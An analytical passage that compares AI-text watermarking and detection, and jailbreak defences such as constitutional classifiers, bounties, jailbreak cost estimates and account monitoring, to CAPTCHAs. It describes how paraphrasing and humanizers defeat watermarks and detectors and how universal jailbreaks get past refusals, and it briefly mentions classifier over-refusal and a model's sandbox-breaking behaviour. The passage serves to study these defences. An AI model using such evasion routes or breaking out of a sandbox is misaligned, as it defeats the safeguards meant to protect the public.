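An AI company can also build a detectable difference into its model's text. A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words and drawing one at random. A watermark uses a secret key to nudge that draw. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) explains that the key and the preceding words determine which candidate words count as "matches" at each step, and the model favours those. Anyone with the key can later count the matches. Readers don't notice the watermark, because the model might have chosen any of the words anyway.

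In Every's illustration, a paragraph of 55 words has eight places where another word would have done as well. The marked version has matches in seven of the eight and ordinary text in four. If each place in unmarked text matches half the time, the chance of seven or more matches out of eight is

(8 + 1) / 2⁸ = 3.5%

That is far too high for an accusation based on one paragraph. In a text with 200 such places, the same rate would give 175 matches. Unmarked text would average 100, usually between about 86 and 114, and would practically never reach 175. A weaker nudge takes a longer text to detect. Some texts also leave few places for a mark. For example, a model that has to name Isaac Newton's most famous book can only write *Principia*.

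Google DeepMind has watermarked text from its Gemini models with SynthID since 2024. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* that Anthropic signed a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act and then announced that text from Claude models launched from 2 August 2026 would carry a watermark worldwide. Simons (2026) reports in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* that Claude's watermark builds on SynthID-Text, the text version of SynthID, which Google DeepMind has published.

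In the theorem's terms, a watermark raises TV by changing the distribution of AI text, so the ceiling on detection can be close to 1 even if the writing is otherwise indistinguishable from a person's. This difference remains as language models improve because the model's maker adds it deliberately, much as an issuer vouches for a person by giving them a credential. But the maker can stop adding the watermark at any time, and it does not help detect text from models that lack one. Sadasivan and colleagues therefore argued in 2023 that all the major developers would have to use watermarks.

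Even then, a writer could have a watermarked model do the difficult work and an unmarked one reword the result. In Sadasivan and colleagues' tests of an earlier watermark, five rounds of paraphrasing cut detection from 99.3% to 9.7% at a 1% false-positive rate. They also showed that an attacker could query a watermarked model many times, learn which words it favoured and write a text that the detector would wrongly attribute to the model. Keverenge reports that Claude's watermark can survive some editing, but that is a much weaker test than five rounds of paraphrasing.

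The maker of a model also controls who can check for its mark. Anthropic had not yet published tools for detecting Claude's mark when Southern (2026) described the plan in August, in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*. Southern also says the mark can appear on a person's own writing if Claude has edited it. The mark is therefore evidence that a model produced the wording, but a teacher would still not know whether the ideas came from the student or the model.

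### One school and 10,000 essays

Suppose a school checks 10,000 essays a year, and AI models wrote 2% of them, or 200. Its detector catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly flags 0.5% of human ones, a limit that Jabarian and Imas call stringent and that only Pangram met in their tests without missing much more AI text. The detector then flags

- 200 × 0.90 = 180 AI essays
- 9,800 × 0.005 = 49 human essays

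About one in five of the accused students, 49 out of 229, did nothing wrong. If AI had written half of the essays, the same detector would flag 4,500 AI essays and 25 human ones, so nearly every flag would be right. A score such as "98% AI-generated" therefore cannot give the probability that a particular student cheated unless it accounts for how common cheating is at that school.

Humanizers make flags both rarer and less reliable. If everyone who cheats uses one and the detector catches only 4% of AI essays, the school flags eight AI essays and the same 49 honest ones as before. About six in seven accusations are then false.

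The risk also builds up for each student. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of honest essays and its errors are independent, a student who hands in 30 honest essays over a degree has a 14% chance of being flagged at least once. The errors probably are not independent, since a student whose natural style resembles a model's will be flagged repeatedly while most others never will. In *Pangram is not an oracle*, a newsletter post prompted by a public accusation against a prize-winning short story, Emily (2026) also warns against treating a detector's overall accuracy as a verdict on one text.

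A school can also raise the false-positive rate by counting more kinds of verdict as evidence of AI use. Pangram and GPTZero label some texts "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-positive rates for both on application essays from before ChatGPT when only the label "AI" counts. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and accepted its less confident verdicts.

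Many students use AI only to improve their wording, which some schools allow. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the abstracts that Gemini had reworded, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. An AI did write the final words, and the instructions allowed more than grammar corrections, so these flags are not false positives in the usual sense. But a school that allows such help and punishes every flag would punish students who had followed its rules, while a student who put a wholly AI-written essay through a humanizer would probably go unpunished.

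Pangram also flagged 14.9% of the original human-authored abstracts from 2023 to 2025. The rate was 26.6% in theology and only 2.1% in chemistry. Karr and colleagues take this as a sign that detectors treat academic fields unevenly. However, Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so a general bias against theologians' prose probably does not explain the gap. More theologians than chemists may now be using AI to write, though nobody can confirm this from the abstracts alone.

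### Whether the gap is closing

There is no sign that undisguised AI text is becoming harder to tell from human writing. Pangram missed 1.3% to 2.7% of passages from the leading models of mid-2025 and none of the 297 passages from their successors a year later. The tests used different texts, so this does not prove that detection improved, but the 2023 forecast was that better models would make detection harder. Photograph puzzles stopped separating people from programs once programs could recognise objects, but nothing comparable has happened with undisguised text, even though language models have become far more capable.

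One reason may be that AI companies don't sell pure imitators of human writing. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Xu and colleagues that commercial detectors classify text from base models, which have only learned to predict text, as human. Xu and colleagues built a paraphraser on this finding. The recognisable style seems to come largely from the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. If so, detectors rely on a style that companies have had little reason to remove, and a company that wanted undetectable prose could probably get much closer to it.

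The gap between human writing and disguised AI text has closed at times and then partly reopened, as Undetectable AI's varying success at evading detectors suggests. Jabarian and Imas expect this arms race to continue and recommend regular public audits. Retraining a detector on a new humanizer's output is inexpensive and, unlike adding distortion to a CAPTCHA, requires no extra effort from honest users. But the defender cannot switch to a new task when the old one fails, because the task is always to recognise human writing. As disguised text becomes more like what people write, a detector can catch more of it only by wrongly flagging more human writing.

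## Keeping AI models from answering harmful requests

AI companies train their models to decline requests for help with serious harm, such as making a chemical weapon. Some users try to get around these refusals, and a technique that works is called a jailbreak. Refusal robustness is how reliably a model declines harmful requests despite such attempts.

Keeping AI models from answering harmful requests reverses the roles in a CAPTCHA. The model now does the screening, and the attacker needs a request that a person would recognise as harmful but the model would not. Suppose that people reading every request would catch 99% of the harmful ones, and the model catches 80%. The 19-point difference is the defender's weakness. Progress in AI could help the defender, because this safeguard improves as machines catch up with people, while CAPTCHAs stop working.

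Human judgement is an imperfect standard, though. A request to find security flaws in code reads the same whether it comes from the engineer who maintains the code or from a thief. A model that understood language as well as any person would still have to refuse some honest users or help some dishonest ones.

### Classifiers around the model

A company can also use separate programs to check what goes into a model and what comes out. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote rules in plain English for what to allow and block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry and block advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote harmful and harmless examples based on the rules, which the team used to train two classifiers. One checks the user's request. The other scores the reply for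 harmful content as the model writes it and cuts it off if the score gets too high.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, and nobody got more than six answers that were about as detailed as an unguarded model's.

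One apparently successful entry had benefited from a programming error. After the classifier flagged the reply, the software around it kept sending text for up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words).

The total of 4,720 hours comes to under 12 hours per invited person, so a jailbreak that takes one skilled person a full working week could easily have gone unnoticed. The prototype also refused far more ordinary requests than later versions did.

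Sharma and colleagues then trained a more lenient version and tested it automatically on jailbreak attempts it had not seen in training. The classifiers raised the model's refusal rate on these attempts from 14% to over 95%. They also raised refusals in Claude's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Most of the extra refusals were probably mistakes, since few users ask about chemical weapons. The 405 attackers did not test the lenient version, so the study does not show that a single system could both withstand determined attackers and rarely refuse ordinary users' harmless requests.

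### The 2026 version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, had people attack classifiers of the 2025 design. The testers found four universal jailbreaks and reported that each took 27 hours on average. The researchers then replaced the two separate checks with a classifier that reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it.

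This classifier cost about 50% more to run, so the next version worked in two stages. A small model checks every exchange, and a larger one re-examines the roughly 10% that look suspicious. If the small model costs a third as much as the large one, the average cost of an exchange is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

of what it would cost to run the large model on everything. The first stage can raise many false alarms, because an alarm leads only to a second look. Salman and Bicakci's CAPTCHA solver saves time in the same way.

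In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already calculates while writing its reply, so it adds almost no computation. The table compares the four versions. A high-risk break is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The compute figures are calculated from the ratios in the paper.

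| Version | High-risk breaks per million queries | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and reply | 18.7 (13 breaks) | Four, after 27 hours on average | 1 |
| Reply checked in context | 8.8 (2 breaks) | One, after 100 hours | 1.5 |
| Two stages | 8.8 (5 breaks) | None in the bounty programme, some by other experts | 0.28 |
| Two stages with probes | Lowest of the four | None in over 1,700 hours | Under 0.04 |

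The counts are small enough that, if the first two versions were equally easy to break, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the second about a quarter of the time. The column on universal jailbreaks also mixes two standards. For the first two versions, it counts attacks that got half the detail of an unguarded model. For the last two, testers failed to meet a harder standard, which was to get answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's. Some of the apparent improvement may come from that change.

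The fall in wrongly refused requests is clearer. The final version flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, whereas the classifiers in 2025 had increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Because the classifiers became better at recognising harm, Anthropic could block more attacks while refusing fewer honest users. The designers of text CAPTCHAs never managed to reduce both kinds of error at the same time.

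The third version held up in the bounty programme, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. The result of a bounty therefore depends on who enters as well as on how strong the safeguard is.

### Measuring safeguards in hours and dollars

Researchers increasingly report how much effort a jailbreak takes, much as CAPTCHA researchers moved from pass rates to cost per pass. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes universal jailbreaks for every system the institute had tested. On one system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a technique that was already public. A jailbreak of another system, released six months later, took over 7 hours and required a new technique. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended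 areas.

That is about 40 times as much effort, though two systems are too few to establish a trend. Seven hours of an expert's time is also affordable, since it would cost $1,400 at an assumed $200 an hour and the resulting jailbreak would work for many requests.

Protection varies greatly by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that, by the AI Security Institute's figures, jailbreaking took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute also found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

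For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automatically generated prompts against four leading models. It then estimated how much, in dollars, an attacker with the same tools would spend to find a jailbreak that works on over three-quarters of the harmful requests in a given field.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
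|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyberattacks, $58 for a technique that worked in every field |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,000 (none found) |

Dividing the total spent testing a model by the number of jailbreaks found would be misleading, because many of them may be nearly the same. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a technical report, explains that hundreds of jailbreaks may be minor variants of one technique. If $10,000 of testing turned up 100 variants, the average would be $100 each, but a new attacker might search for a long time before finding the first. The report therefore also estimates the cost of finding just one.

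These estimates are for an attacker who makes little effort. On some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold, and FAR.AI held some attacks back. The automatic grader also missed 21 of the 85 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that human reviewers judged harmful, so that model may be easier to break than estimated.

If one model refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can try another. If all four models could help with a task, the attacker would use Grok, which is the easiest to get past, and better protection for Claude Fable 5 would make no difference. Mixed CAPTCHAs have the same weakness. The strongest safeguards matter most when only the best-protected models can help with a dangerous task.

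### Whether better AI helps the guard

More capable models are not necessarily better at recognising disguised harm. The AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between models' scores on a general science test and their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in score accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute thinks resistance depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into its defences.

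Progress in AI helps companies that use it for defence. Anthropic's classifiers are language models, and newer ones cut the cost of running the second stage to about a third. But attackers also benefit, as the experts with automated tools showed.

Attackers can also study a defence before designing their attack, as they could with CAPTCHAs. Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 that most of the published defences they examined failed against such adaptive attacks. A live service also gives attackers feedback, because they can see whether the model refused.

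Attackers learn less from this feedback than from a CAPTCHA, however. A visitor who gets past a CAPTCHA knows the answer was right, but a model's reply may be wrong, and a user without expertise can't tell. Jailbreaks can make such errors more common. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. They warn that attackers can probably find other techniques that reduce accuracy less.

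### Repairs, secrets and watched accounts

In a laboratory, an attacker can study a published defence for as long as they like. A company that runs its model as an online service has more ways to respond to attacks. For example, it can keep its filters secret, which is why Sharma and colleagues left out some details of theirs.

Secrecy alone did not protect text CAPTCHAs for long, and an attacker can probe a secret filter by sending it requests. But each request comes through an account that the company can watch. Suppose 5% of attempts get through, independently of one another. Someone who makes 14 attempts has a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one answer. If the company closes the account after three blocked attempts, the attacker has to keep opening new ones. As with limits on internet addresses, this helps only if opening a new account takes the attacker money or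 effort.

A company can also repair its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a case that began on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

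After learning of the Amazon report, the US government put export controls on both models on 12 June, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

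The repair took less than three weeks, while Yahoo took 21 months to replace its first text CAPTCHA after researchers announced a way to break it. But honest users lost access for most of the repair, and the new classifier flagged more of their routine coding requests. Anthropic could have kept some of these users online if they had had a credential to prove their nationality.

It is also unclear how serious the break was. Anthropic says every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker had earlier claimed a jailbreak, soon after the launch, and that the company said it was not a real one. Everyone can agree on whether a program passed a CAPTCHA, but a company and its critics may disagree about whether a safeguard let through a harmful answer, and the company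 has an interest in saying that it did not.

Anthropic is drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate the severity of jailbreaks. The rating would depend on how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack and how easily other people could find it. The first criterion depends on what other models can do, so the same jailbreak could be rated less severe as weaker models improve.

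### The cost to honest users

Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the filter will reach only harmless material. This safety margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. To make the margin less of a burden, the company sends blocked requests to an older, less capable model instead of refusing them.

When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. At the June launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests for this reason. Mythos 5, which doesn't have those classifiers, scored far higher on tests of skills such as writing exploits. The classifiers therefore worked well on undisguised requests, but they also kept honest engineers from using the better model.

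In September, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider margin because the model was more capable in cybersecurity. Anthropic reported fewer unintended blocks than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Fable 5.2 followed in November. In early testing, it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

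The company says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, they have become better at telling honest requests from harmful ones, as the classifiers did between 2025 and 2026. But a looser filter would also block fewer requests, so the fall in blocks is good news only if the company is right about robustness.

Some requests will remain ambiguous no matter how good classifiers become. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, the less restricted version. For these users, the company relies on checking who is asking, as websites did when puzzles could no longer distinguish people from programs. Like any issuer of credentials, it then has to worry about stolen accounts and dishonest applicants.

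### When one success is enough

An attacker pays once to find a jailbreak and can then reuse it. If finding it costs *F*, each request costs *a*, and the jailbreak yields *N* answers before the company closes it, then

cost per harmful answer = *a* + *F*/*N*

If the search for a jailbreak costs $14,000 (*F*), it adds 14 cents to the cost of each answer when the jailbreak yields 100,000 answers, and $140 when it yields 100. Blocking the jailbreak quickly can therefore make a fraud that needs many answers unprofitable, just as a site can defeat a spammer by closing accounts early.

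Someone who wants to build a weapon may need only a few dozen answers. That person cares about the total cost, *F*, and a well-funded group could afford $14,000. A repair three weeks later would also come too late, because a company can't take back an answer the way a website can delete a fake account. A CAPTCHA that stops 99% of spam accounts is mostly successful, but a safeguard that stops 99% of people trying to build weapons may still let through the one who does the most damage.

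Sharma and colleagues reply that one answer is rarely enough. A person without expertise would need detailed help with many steps and could not check whether it was right, so they concentrate on universal jailbreaks. Suppose a project needs correct answers to ten independent questions. A model that is right 74.2% of the time gets all ten right about 5% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers its accuracy to 49%, the chance falls to less than one in a thousand. The example is unrealistic because users can repeat a question or look things up, but it shows how an imperfect safeguard can still protect against people with little knowledge. The safeguard offers less protection against experts, who need fewer answers and can spot the wrong ones.

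### Models that anyone can download

Most of these defences disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor accounts or add a new classifier. Users can switch off any separate filters and cheaply remove the model's trained tendency to refuse. If someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can publish a corrected version, but the jailbreak still works on old copies. Davies reports that models with published weights are 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

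Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. This protection would remain after someone downloads the model. The AI Security Institute describes early evidence that this approach can work without harming useful abilities, but it is still unclear how precisely developers can target it.

Keeping a model closed therefore mostly delays attackers' access to its abilities. In cybersecurity, the AI Security Institute found that the downloadable models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was 6 to 10 months. If it stays as short as it is now, even perfect safeguards on a new closed model would delay attackers by only about half a year. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, whereas CAPTCHA designers could replace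 a broken puzzle with a new one.

The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", because defenders can use it to prepare. Mozilla has spent 2026 using successive Claude models to find and fix flaws in its Firefox browser. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told Anthropic that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs. But he also said that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many as Mythos 5.1, so Firefox still had flaws that the earlier model had missed.
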